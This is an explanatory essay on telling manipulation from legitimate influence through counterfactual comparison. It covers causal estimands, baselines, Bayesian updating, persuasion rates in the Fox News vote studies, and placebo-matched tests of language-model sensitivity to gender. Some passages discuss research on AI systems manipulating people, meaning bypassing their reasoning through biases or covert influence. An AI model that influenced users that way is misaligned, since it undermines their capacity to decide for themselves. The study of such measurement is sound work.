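# Telling manipulation from legitimate influence by counterfactual comparison

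## When does changing a choice count as manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor an honest appeal to reasons. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and AI researchers all study it, and much of their evidence comes from comparing what someone chose after an attempt to influence them with what the same person would have chosen without it. The comparison is counterfactual because the second choice never took place. It can show that an influence changed the choice, but it is harder to tell whether the change was due to manipulation or was a sensible response to new information.

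Suppose a purchasing agent, human or software, chooses a supplier for each of a company's orders. It picks supplier A in 30 of 100 orders. In another 100 orders, it first reads a message about supplier A and then picks A 45 times. To judge whether the message manipulated the agent, as in any dispute of this kind, we need to know more than these counts. We also need to know what to compare the choices with, how much they ordinarily vary, and what standard of proper updating to apply. Updating means changing a belief or choice as far as the new evidence warrants. Steering means moving a choice toward an outcome the influencer has picked, with or without giving good evidence, so the same message can steer the agent and also lead it to update.

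### Two choices, one of them never made

Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. For a single order, Y(1) is the agent's choice if it reads the message and Y(0) is its choice if it does not, where choosing A counts as 1 and any other choice counts as 0. The effect of the message on that order is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the agent picks A only because of the message, −1 if the message stops it from picking A, and 0 if the message doesn't change whether it picks A.

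Nobody can observe both terms of that subtraction. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year gives the child's score under the new programme, but nobody can observe the score the same child would have had under the old one. An experimenter can flick a light switch on and off and compare the results, but only by assuming that the room responds the same way whenever the test takes place and that the first flick does not affect the second. The second assumption fails for a human buyer, who cannot return to the state of not having read a message.

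Software is closer to the light switch, because an engineer can restore a saved copy of the agent and give it the same order again without the message. But if the agent's choices involve chance, two runs on identical input may differ. The engineer then learns how often the agent picks A under each condition, but not what would have happened on one particular run. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines the effect in a single case by holding every chance factor fixed and changing only the intervention. It distinguishes this effect from the average effect and notes that no one can check an estimate of it against the facts. In the paper's example, a drug has an average effect of 0.5, so a doctor who gives it decides well on the information available, but this doesn't show what would have happened to this patient without the drug.

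### What random assignment recovers

Holland avoids the problem by estimating the average effect over many cases instead of the effect in a single case. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the orders, which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so the two means can be estimated from different orders. For the purchasing agent, the estimate is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

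The subtraction works only if the orders with the message resemble the orders without it. Suppose the message has no effect, and the agent picks A in 45 percent of large orders and 30 percent of small ones. If the seller sends the message with every large order and no small ones, the subtraction still gives a difference of 15 percentage points. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that pass each user's question to one of several language models. If the harder questions go to the larger model, that model may look worse than it is. Random assignment solves this problem. When a coin toss decides which orders come with the message, the choice is unrelated to the order's size or anything else about it, so the difference between the two groups estimates the message's average effect.

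An average effect can hide how many choices a message changed. The 15 points fit a message that won 15 orders in every 100 for A and changed nothing else. They fit equally well a message that won 45 and lost 30, and so changed three choices out of four. Random assignment cannot distinguish these cases, since both give 30 orders without the message and 45 with it. Likewise, a message that attracts 20 buyers and repels 20 others has an average effect of zero. Holland warns that when effects vary widely from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully one estimates it. It may therefore be irrelevant to a particular buyer who complains of having been manipulated.

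So it matters which quantity a study is meant to estimate. Social scientists call this quantity the estimand, and *What Is Your Estimand?* recommends stating it in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model. "The effect of the message" is too vague. The average effect on all the company's orders is an estimand, and so is the average effect on orders where A and its nearest rival charge the same price. Another is the persuasion rate, which is the share of agents the influence won over among those who would not have made the choice otherwise. Here that group is 70 in 100, and the persuasion rate is about 21 percent if the message put nobody off.

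### Compared with what?

An estimand must also specify the comparison condition, which is what the agent encounters instead of the influence. Holland holds that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if that other cause is only the absence of the first. The supplier example has so far used silence as the comparison. Suppose the message contains A's delivery record and some warm words about the company, and that a plain sheet with the same delivery record leads the agent to pick A 43 times in 100. The message then raises A's share of choices by 15 points compared with silence, but by only 2 points compared with the plain sheet. If a rival's message would reduce A's share to 20 in 100, A's message raises it by 25 points compared with the rival's. All three figures would be correct, so a critic and a defender of the message could each quote the one they preferred.

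The comparison with plain facts looks the most useful for detecting manipulation, because it removes the effect of what the agent could have learned from the record alone. The remaining 2 points still don't prove manipulation, since a seller's warm words may carry a little information of their own, and a clearer layout may simply have made the record easier to read.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains why an agent's earlier self is a poor baseline for comparison. People change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better, as when a news service brings a reader's beliefs up to date. If the agent bought little from A in March and a lot in April, the message may be responsible, but so may a price cut. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the "natural shifts" that would have occurred without the system under study, and use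 those as the baseline. This is a better baseline, though someone still has to decide what counts as natural.

### Beyond how much ordinary variation?

Choices vary even when no one is trying to influence them. If the agent has a 30 percent chance of picking A on each order, independently of the others, then two batches of 100 orders with no message in either will differ by about 13 percentage points or more one time in twenty. The observed difference of 15 points is slightly larger than that. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around it runs from about 2 points to about 28, so the message's effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly doubling A's share.

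More data would narrow the interval, to between one and two points on either side with 10,000 orders in each group, but it would not remove the agent's sensitivity to trivial changes in the task. Baseline variance here includes differences between repetitions and between harmless rewordings of the same task. If listing the suppliers in another order shifts A's share by 12 points, then a 15-point shift after a message is weak evidence that the message's content had any special effect. A careful experimenter would measure the effect of such trivial changes first.

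### Influence of some kind

Suppose the 15-point difference holds up with a proper comparison condition and random assignment, and is far larger than chance or rewording would produce. The experimenter has then shown what the political scientist Robert Dahl called power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route has power over the drivers, but someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right does not, since they would do so anyway.

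Dahl then measured the amount of power as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B acts in a certain way if A does something, p2 is the probability if A does not, and M stands for the German *Macht*. In one example, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 otherwise, so M is 0.3. In another, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl does not change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones in the course raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. For the purchasing agent, M is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, which is the same as the average effect. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably here, and noted that the measure does not depend on what A intends.

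M does not distinguish the threat to Jones, which is coercion, from the president's appeal, which might be a sober argument about the deficit. Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in Politics* that Dahl's definition is broad enough to include physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion. The purchasing agent's choices could rise from 30 to 45 because the message contained an accurate delivery record, because it contained an invented one, because the seller threatened to hold back spare parts from anyone who bought elsewhere, or because a countdown clock rushed the agent into skipping the comparison it would normally have made. The counts, the average effect and the confidence interval would be identical in all four cases.

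We have to distinguish kinds of influence by how they work. Most of the definitions below follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. Rational persuaders offer relevant facts and sound reasons, are open about their goals, and succeed only if the evidence withstands the other party's scrutiny. Coercion forcibly narrows the other party's options, as the threat over spare parts does. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the other party's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and on this account deception is a special case of it. These boundaries are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most rival accounts by whether they emphasize bypassed reason, trickery or pressure,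 and finds clear cases of manipulation that each group has trouble covering.

Akbulut and colleagues measure how far people's beliefs and behaviour move after a conversation with an AI model. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative passages may both have contributed to it. They also hold that the process of manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails. On that view, even if M is zero, the sender may still have wronged the agent by trying to manipulate them.

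Carroll and colleagues list four things that definitions of manipulation by AI systems draw on: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The supplier counts don't directly measure any of these. Harm is the closest, because one definition they discuss is also counterfactual: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off on balance without it. But applying that definition requires comparing how well the orders turned out, and the counts only record which supplier won them.

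### How far should the message have moved the agent?

Even if the size of a change doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, the gap between that change and the one the evidence warranted may. The usual standard for the warranted change is Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent thinks it 50 percent likely that supplier A delivers faster than its rivals, then sees a delivery record that is twice as likely if A is faster. In a group of 100 faster suppliers and 100 others, 60 of the faster ones and 30 of the others might have such a record. Of the 90 suppliers with the record, 60 are faster, so the agent should now be about 67 percent confident that A is faster.

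The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the evidence is twice as likely, even odds become two to one. An agent that went from 50 percent to 80 percent on the same record would have reached odds of four to one, twice what the record supports. This separates proper updating from excess, at least in theory. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) makes the separation explicit in an economic model of a politician and a voter. The politician either discloses evidence or tells a story designed to make the voter recall some memories rather than others. The equation for the voter's belief has one term for rational updating and another for the indirect effect of the manipulation. These terms can be written down because the model specifies what the voter believed beforehand and what each signal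 was worth, but an experimenter seldom knows either.

The starting belief matters most. An agent that gave A's speed only a 20 percent chance should rise to 33 percent on the same record that takes its colleague from 50 to 67 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the question of which starting beliefs are acceptable the problem of the priors. Some Bayesians accept any coherent set of starting beliefs. Others also require the beliefs to be unbiased, which roughly means spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. On the first view, two agents can read the same message and reach very different beliefs even though both updated properly.

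Judging a change in choice takes a further step, because a choice flips at a threshold while belief moves by degrees. Suppose the agent picks A whenever it is more than 60 percent confident that A is faster. Under Bayes' rule, the delivery record should then change the choice in exactly those orders where the agent's confidence began between about 43 and 60 percent. If 15 orders in 100 began in that band, a rise from 30 to 45 choices of A is what the rule requires. If only 3 did, the agent moved much too far, and if 40 did, it moved too little. The choice counts are the same in all three cases, so a study that records only choices cannot distinguish them.

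A measured excess doesn't prove manipulation, because the agent may have shifted more than the evidence justified by mistakenly overrating an honest record. The sender may also be at fault when the agent updates perfectly. For example, a seller might send a true delivery record but leave out a dismal record on defects. This steers the agent toward A, even if the agent draws exactly the right conclusion from what it saw.

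## Fox News and the share of viewers it persuaded

Rupert Murdoch's Fox News Channel went on air in October 1996, a month before a presidential election, and few American cable systems carried it at first. By the November 2000 election, about a fifth of towns with cable had it. Its political coverage was to the right of CNN's and the main networks'. *The Fox News Effect*, a 2007 paper by the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan, used this uneven spread to test whether the channel had changed votes. Cable companies decided which towns got the channel, so the study had to compare towns similar enough that the decision was close to random.

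### Neighbouring towns with and without the channel

Most towns had a single cable company, so whether a household could watch Fox News depended a good deal on which company served its town. Each company had room for a limited number of channels, and Fox News had to negotiate for a place, often displacing another channel. TCI, a large company, signed early, and by 2000 its successor offered Fox News in 32.5 percent of the towns it served. Adelphia signed late and offered it in 7.5 percent.

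DellaVigna and Kaplan matched cable listings, census figures and election results for 9,256 towns in 28 states. They compared how much the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News. Before any adjustments, the share rose by 5.9 points in towns with Fox News and 7.1 points in towns without it. But the Fox towns were larger and more urban, and their cable systems had many more channels. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore weighted each town by its votes, adjusted for demographics and cable system size, and compared only towns in the same congressional district. They then estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 points. Comparing towns within the same county gave an estimate of 0.7 points. Across the country, a gain in this range amounts to about 200,000 votes.

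The adjustments reversed the sign of the result, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the remaining differences between neighbouring towns were accidental. After the adjustments, a town's vote in 1996 did not predict whether it would get the channel. The paper also tests for an effect in places and years where Fox News couldn't have had one. Towns that got the channel between 2000 and 2003 should show no effect in the 2000 election, and their estimated difference was −0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.12. Towns that had it by 2000 should show no effect in earlier elections. Their Republican share rose by 0.24 points less than their neighbours' between 1992 and 1996, and by 0.26 points more between 1988 and 1992. Neither difference is statistically significant, but these two checks cover fewer than half the towns, and their margins of error could hide an earlier drift about as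 large as the smaller estimate of the channel's effect. The check on towns that got the channel later is much more precise.

Votes also shift a great deal between elections without any new channel. The average swing to the Republicans between the two elections was 3.5 points, with a standard deviation across towns of 4 points. An effect of half a point would be undetectable in a single town, so detecting it takes data from thousands of towns.

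An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It counted every town equally, covered four fewer states and included several hundred towns with doubtful data. Counting towns equally lowers the estimates by about 0.3 points, probably because the channel had less effect in small rural places. The later version weighted towns by votes, so it estimated a partly different quantity, the effect for the average voter rather than the average town.

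Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found a more serious problem. Nielsen's records of cable line-ups show that nearly 40 percent of the places the original study counted as having no Fox News on cable did have it. With more accurate data, the estimated gain falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. One might have expected a rise, because mislabelling so many towns should have made the original estimate too low.

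Every town in the sample could get CNN, so the comparison condition is other television news. The estimates therefore measure the effect of adding Fox News to what viewers already had. The design works whether Fox News leaned right or was in the centre with the other channels to its left.

### From towns to viewers

Most people in the Fox towns didn't watch Fox News, so a gain of half a point across a whole town could mean a large effect on those who did. The persuasion rate is meant to measure that effect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of studies on consumers, voters, donors and investors, give its simplest form:

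f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the group the sender targets, and C is the control group. The y terms are the shares of each group that take the action, and the e terms are the shares that receive the message. The last term, y0, is the share that would take the action if there were no message. Suppose a mailing campaign raises turnout by 1 point, but only 10 percent of the targeted voters receive the mailer, and 80 percent would have voted anyway. Then f = 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, so the mailer persuaded half of the people it could have persuaded.

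Persuasion rates put very different studies on one scale by adjusting for exposure. Fox News changed vote share by about 0.4 points, an independent Russian television channel by 2.2 points and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* by 11.2 points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report persuasion rates of about 12, 10 and 20 percent, respectively.

The Fox News calculation needs an extra correction because a party's vote share leaves out people who stay at home. A viewer who switches from the Democrats adds a Republican vote and removes a Democratic one, while a former non-voter only adds a Republican vote. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore use this formula:

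f = (vT − vC) / [(eT − eC)(1 − r)] × (1 − r) × tC × tT / d

- vT − vC is the difference in Republican vote share between towns with and without the channel, which is 0.0042 or 0.0069.
- eT − eC is the difference in the share of residents who watch it.
- r is the share of adults who would vote Republican anyway, so 1 − r is the share left to persuade.
- tC and tT are the turnout rates in the two kinds of town, both 0.56.
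- d is the share of adults who vote Democratic, about 0.306.

The two (1 − r) terms cancel, and the turnout correction is 1.024, so the persuasion rate depends almost entirely on the gains in votes and audience. The audience figures come from survey data for 568 of the towns. Respondents kept a diary of their viewing for a week, and anyone who watched a full half-hour of a channel counted as part of its audience. Having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents in its audience by 3.7 percentage points in the comparison within districts and 2.5 points within counties. The corresponding persuasion rates are 12 and 28 percent, though the paper gives the range as 11 to 28.

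A looser measure asks people whether they watched the channel at any time in the past seven days. "The Fox News Effect" has no direct estimate of the increase in this audience, so it multiplies the diary figures by 3.43, the ratio between CNN's audiences on the two measures. That gives audience gains of 12.7 percent of residents within districts and 8.6 percent within counties. The persuasion rate within districts is 1.024 × 0.0042 / 0.1271, or about 3 percent, and the rate within counties is about 8 percent. Fox News's own ratio was closer to 4.7, which would lower these rates to about 2.5 and 6 percent.

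Both measures divide the same extra votes by different numbers of people. If someone who saw ten minutes of Fox News changed their vote, the diary measure credits that vote to the heavier viewers, which makes them look easier to persuade. The recall measure spreads the votes over everyone who remembers watching, including people who barely did. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 48 percent around the 28 percent estimate.

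### Messages that win some and lose others

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2019) defines the persuasion rate in terms of potential outcomes, as P(Y(1) = 1 given Y(0) = 0). For Fox News, this is the share of people who would vote Republican if they watched the channel, among those who would not vote Republican without watching it.

Nobody can count this share directly, so Jun and Lee assume monotonicity, meaning that the message moves no one in the opposite direction. Anyone who would vote Republican without Fox News would still do so after watching it. Under this assumption, the rate equals the average effect divided by the share of people left to persuade. For the supplier's message, that is 15/70, or 21 percent.

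Without monotonicity, the same counts allow much higher rates. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give the limits. The lowest possible rate is still 15/70. The highest is the share who choose A with the message divided by the share who would not choose it without, which is 45/70, or 64 percent. The two cases that random assignment could not tell apart, set out here for 100 orders, produce these limits:

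| What the agent does | Message loses no orders | Message loses 30 orders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picks A with or without the message | 30 | 0 |
| Picks A only with the message | 15 | 45 |
| Picks A only without the message | 0 | 30 |
| Never picks A | 55 | 25 |
| Persuasion rate | 15/70 = 21% | 45/70 = 64% |

In the cases in between, the message must win one more order for each order it loses to keep the total at 45, and each extra win raises the persuasion rate by 1.4 percentage points. If it loses 7 orders, for example, it must win 22, and the rate is 31 percent. A divisive message can therefore have a much higher persuasion rate than a mild one with the same average effect.

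Jun and Lee note that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance, so the monotonicity assumption is least secure where someone suspects manipulation. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe a field experiment that hints at such resistance. Households in Virginia got free subscriptions to either the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times*. The Democratic vote rose in both groups, although the rise among those offered the *Times* was not statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that both papers carried the same good news about the Democratic candidate.

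In one case in the 2025 paper, Jun and Lee themselves doubt the assumption. They use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off that determines who receives an influence. The cut-off here is the date in 1905 when the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*. At that date, the estimated share of newspaper articles with anti-vaccine content jumped from 18 to 24 percent, or to 30 percent with a correction for bias in the estimates. The ruling may have provoked opposition, but it could also have won some papers over to vaccination, so Jun and Lee treat the resulting persuasion rates, 6 and 14 percent, as lower limits. Their formula for the upper limit gives 29 and 36 percent. Only the 14 percent figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely.

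### When some people never see the message

In the supplier example, the agent read every message. With television, many people don't watch a channel even when they can, and some watch it without cable. The older formula accounts for this by dividing the change in votes by the change in audience, which gives the average effect on compliers, the people who watch if their cable system carries the channel and don't otherwise. But the formula then divides by the share left to persuade in the whole population. Jun and Lee point out that this combines an effect on compliers with a correction based on the whole population, so in general the result is not the persuasion rate of any population.

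In the supplier example, the older formula can give a persuasion rate above 100 percent. Suppose the agent opens the message in only 20 of every 100 orders, and would never pick A in those 20 without it. With the message, it picks A in 16 of them. In the other 80 orders, the agent picks A 30 times whatever the seller sends, so A's total rises from 30 to 46. The older formula gives 0.16 / 0.20 / 0.70 = 1.14, or 114 percent. The true rate among the orders where the agent opened the message is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent.

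Jun and Lee found the same thing in real data from the *Washington Post* experiment. They counted people as exposed if they read a newspaper at least several times a week. The free subscription raised the share exposed by 6.4 percentage points and the share voting Democratic by 5.0 points. About 70 percent of the control group did not vote Democratic, and using that figure for the unknown share left to persuade, the older formula gives a rate of 110 percent. Because the survey recorded reading and voting for the same individuals, they could also estimate the rate among compliers, at 81 percent, but even the 80 percent confidence interval runs from 12 to 100 percent. For everyone in the sample, the rate could be from 7 to 63 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

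Nobody can repeat this calculation with the Fox News data, because the votes are totals for each town and the viewing figures come from a separate survey. If people who started watching Fox News when it arrived on cable were already more Republican than their neighbours, fewer of them were left to persuade, and the formula understates their persuasion rate; it overstates the rate if they were less Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan assume that Republicans were no more likely to watch than anyone else, and acknowledge that their estimate is too low if Republicans were more likely to.

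The data are even less informative about what would happen if every adult watched. Under monotonicity, the lower limit on the persuasion rate in that case is the rise in the share of adults voting Republican divided by the share left to persuade, and it is below 1 percent here. Jun and Lee show that when votes and viewing come from separate sources, an upper limit below 100 percent exists only if more people receive the message than take the action. Even by the recall measure, only about a fifth of residents in the Fox towns watched the channel, while about a quarter of adults voted Republican, so there is no useful upper limit.

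Other well-known figures look less certain on the same analysis. In a New Haven experiment, door-to-door canvassing had a persuasion rate of 15.6 percent by the older formula. The analysis shows only that the rate was at least 4.3 percent among all voters in the study and at least 8.6 percent among the compliers, who could be reached only by the canvass.

The 2025 paper applies this to a border within the Italian region of Piedmont. The west had switched to digital television before the 2010 regional election and the east had not. Silvio Berlusconi had influence over most of the old analogue channels, so switching reduced people's exposure to coverage that favoured him. Nearly all western households had digital television, compared with 40 percent in the east. Berlusconi's coalition won 54 percent of the vote in the east and 5.6 percentage points less in the west. By the older formula, the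 switch turned away 17 percent of the people who would otherwise have voted for him. Jun and Lee estimate that the rate for voters at the border was somewhere from 10 to 49 percent. The older formula's 17 percent falls within that range, but they conclude that it isn't a valid rate for any meaningful group.

### Learning about the channel, or being led by it

Whatever the exact rate, some viewers changed their votes, and they may have had good reason to. DellaVigna and Kaplan compare two explanations. In the rational one, viewers hear favourable coverage of George W. Bush in 2000 without knowing how biased the channel is, so they credit the praise partly to bias and partly to Bush's merits, and think somewhat better of him. As they learn that the channel would praise almost any Republican, they should stop giving its praise much weight, because praise that is equally likely for a good candidate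 and a poor one doesn't change a Bayesian's odds. In the nonrational explanation, viewers never discount the bias enough and stay persuaded.

The rational explanation therefore predicts that the effect will fade. The authors tested this with the 2004 election. If the effect had faded, towns that already had Fox News in 2000 should have lost some of their Republican gain relative to other towns. Instead, their Republican share rose by a further 0.2 points, though this rise is not statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of 0.6. This is good evidence that the original gain of 0.4 points did not vanish, but the gain may have shrunk by as much as two-fifths.

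The comparison towns had also changed by then, since more than half the towns in the data had Fox News on cable by 2003. Any Republican gain in the towns that had just received it would have narrowed the gap, even if the effect in the older Fox towns was permanent. The gap didn't narrow, which makes complete fading still less likely. "The Fox News Effect" adds that the channel's slant should already have been clear by 2000, so viewers had little left to learn about it.

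The effect could have persisted for other reasons. DellaVigna and Kaplan mention that the audience may have grown in the towns that had the channel first. Each viewer could then have learned to discount the coverage while new viewers, who had not yet learned to, kept the total effect up. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on the same viewers over time, which town-level votes don't provide.

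Rational learning doesn't always fade either. If a supplier's delivery record is accurate, a buyer who learns of it has no reason to change back later. Fox News may have given viewers true information about candidates or policies that they had not heard elsewhere, and a sensible viewer would continue to believe it. Only the part of the effect that comes from mistaking bias for evidence is predicted to fade. The channel also broadcast new material every day, so viewers in 2004 were responding to different coverage than viewers in 2000 were.

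The effect may not have come from beliefs about the candidates. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a gain of 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel barely covered, and interpreted this as a general ideological shift. They could not tell whether it came from slanted reporting or from the choice of topics, such as national security, that favour Republicans. Emphasising a topic can change votes without any false statements. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also distinguish models in which a message changes what people believe from models in which it changes what they want. A lasting change in what people want would look the same in the election results as a lasting failure to discount bias.

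Martin and Yurukoglu studied later elections, when Fox News had a larger audience. Nearly every cable system carried it by then, so they compared places by its channel number rather than by whether it was available. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, close to the popular channels. Lowering the channel number by one standard deviation raised viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week, and raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among those whose viewing it affected. Satellite subscribers in the same areas had a single national line-up, and their viewing did not follow the local cable position, so cable companies were probably not giving Fox News better positions where people already liked it.

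"Bias in Cable News: Persuasion and Polarization" then uses a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened without Fox News on cable. By this estimate, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The paper attributes the growth in this effect to increasingly conservative coverage and a larger audience, which roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008. So the total effect could have grown even if individual viewers were becoming more sceptical.

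The same model gives persuasion rates of 58 percent in 2000, 27 percent in 2004 and 28 percent in 2008. It assumes that an hour of viewing pulls a person toward the channel's position with the same strength every year, and that viewing never pushes anyone away from that position, so the drop after 2000 can't show that viewers learned to resist the channel. The rates also count every viewer who started as a Democrat and ended the election cycle as a Republican supporter, including any who would have switched anyway, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3 to 28 percent in the original study.

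A more direct test of rational updating is whether people give less weight to sources they have reason to distrust. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study of newspaper endorsements that found an effect on voters only when a paper backed a candidate from the party it usually opposed. Readers learn little from a paper that always endorses the same party, and they seem to have discounted such endorsements.

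Results for investors were more mixed. Stock analysts are more likely to recommend a company's shares if their firm also does investment banking for it. In a 2007 study, large trades, which mostly come from institutions, did not respond to "buy" recommendations from analysts with this conflict of interest. Small trades, which mostly come from individuals, responded to them as readily as to recommendations from analysts without the conflict. The same message could therefore mislead some investors and be harmless to others.

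## A patient's gender in a medical question: measuring ordinary variation in choices

A language model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to whatever an experimenter is studying. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this with 919 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They kept only diagnosis questions where the patient's gender made no medical difference. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions when they swapped every gendered word, such as "he" for "she" and "male" for "female". It changed its answer to 14.1 percent when they reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, so the first figure by itself is not good evidence of gender bias.

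A gap of 0.8 points could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27). A larger, 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the rewording. This gap was statistically significant (p = 0.038). So gender did affect the larger model's answers, but the excess over rewording was only about a fifth of the 7.4 percent.

### Two changes in one edit

Changing "he" to "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording of the prompt. An experimenter can't change the gender without changing the wording, because the model receives only text. The experimenter can also make the change in many ways, such as using new pronouns, a new first name or a line reading "gender: female", and each may affect the answer by a different amount.

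In causal inference, an intervention that bundles several changes is called a compound treatment. The usual analysis assumes that every version of a treatment has the same effect, which statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. If this assumption fails, "the effect of the patient's gender" is as vague an estimand as "the effect of the message". One remedy is to try many wordings and check that the effect holds across all of them. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of rewording alone, much as a drug trial uses a placebo to estimate the effect of taking a pill.

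Persuasive messages have the same problem. Adding "best seller" to a product page makes a claim about the product, but it also lengthens the page and shifts the other words.

### Building a fair comparison

The placebo should change about as much text as the edit being tested. In one test, Yang and colleagues reworded between 5 and 60 percent of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) in descriptions of patients. As the rewording increased, the share of changed answers about whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6 to 14 percent. The tested edit would therefore seem too weak next to a heavier placebo and too strong next to a lighter one.

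To prevent this, they measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed in a description. They then had another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original until the share of changed tokens matched to within half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, so the matched paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

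The simplest way to measure the result is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes. It overlooks any change that stops short of a different answer. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 95 to 85 percent, its most likely answer is still "yes". Jensen-Shannon divergence picks up such shifts by comparing the full probabilities P and Q before and after the edit:

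JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)], summed over the possible answers k

M is the average of the two sets of probabilities, and KL measures how far each set is from that average. The result ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. The fall from 95 to 85 percent gives about 0.02.

Neither measure records direction. If every gender swap pushed the answer toward the same diagnosis while paraphrases scattered answers at random, the two flip rates could still be equal. For someone looking for steering, that would be a serious omission. A signed regression supplies the direction. It codes a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, and estimates β in

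change in score = β × direction of swap + error

where the change is the difference from the paraphrased version. Shifts that scatter both ways average out to a β near zero, and shifts that follow the patient's gender do not.

The test for divergence is paired. For each description, the researchers subtract the divergence after the paraphrase from the divergence after the targeted edit, and test whether the average difference is above zero. Some cases are so close that almost any edit would change the choice, while others are clear-cut, and comparing each case with itself removes that variation.

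### Which effects remained

An earlier study, MedPerturb, concluded that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated its first analysis with 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models. Each model answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests or a referral. The four kinds of edit were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colourful language. With five metrics, this made 120 tests, each comparing an edit with the matched paraphrases.

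Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender. If no edit had any special effect, the corrected threshold would produce about 0.5 false positives on average across the 120 tests. The five results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though they are not independent, because several metrics describe the same answers. The paraphrases were also often shorter than the colourful rewrites, which somewhat exaggerated the effect of colourful language.

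The other 115 results don't prove that the edits had no effect. A sample of 100 descriptions can miss a small effect, and a paraphrase that slightly changes the medical meaning makes ordinary variation look larger than it is. The method does detect large effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and then asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers 87 and 96 percent of the time.

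It also found a real bias in a different dataset. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce its probability from 50 to 38 percent if the model were evenly split. Few biographies were close to evenly split, so the gender swap changed the answer only about 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The regression therefore shows a consistent shift away from "professor" that is barely visible in the flip rate.

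This makes another of their null results less convincing. In a reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about matters of social importance, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. The tests did not distinguish any of the 14 demographic changes from a paraphrase, but they ignored the direction of the shifts. Paraphrases can move individual answers just as far, but if they move them in both directions, the average shift will be smaller, so a test that accounted for direction might have reached a different conclusion.

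### How often a model disagrees with itself

Even with identical wording, a model's answers vary, because it usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example receives the same order again and again, and picks supplier A 30 percent of the time. Two runs disagree if the first picks A and the second doesn't, or the other way round:

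0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42

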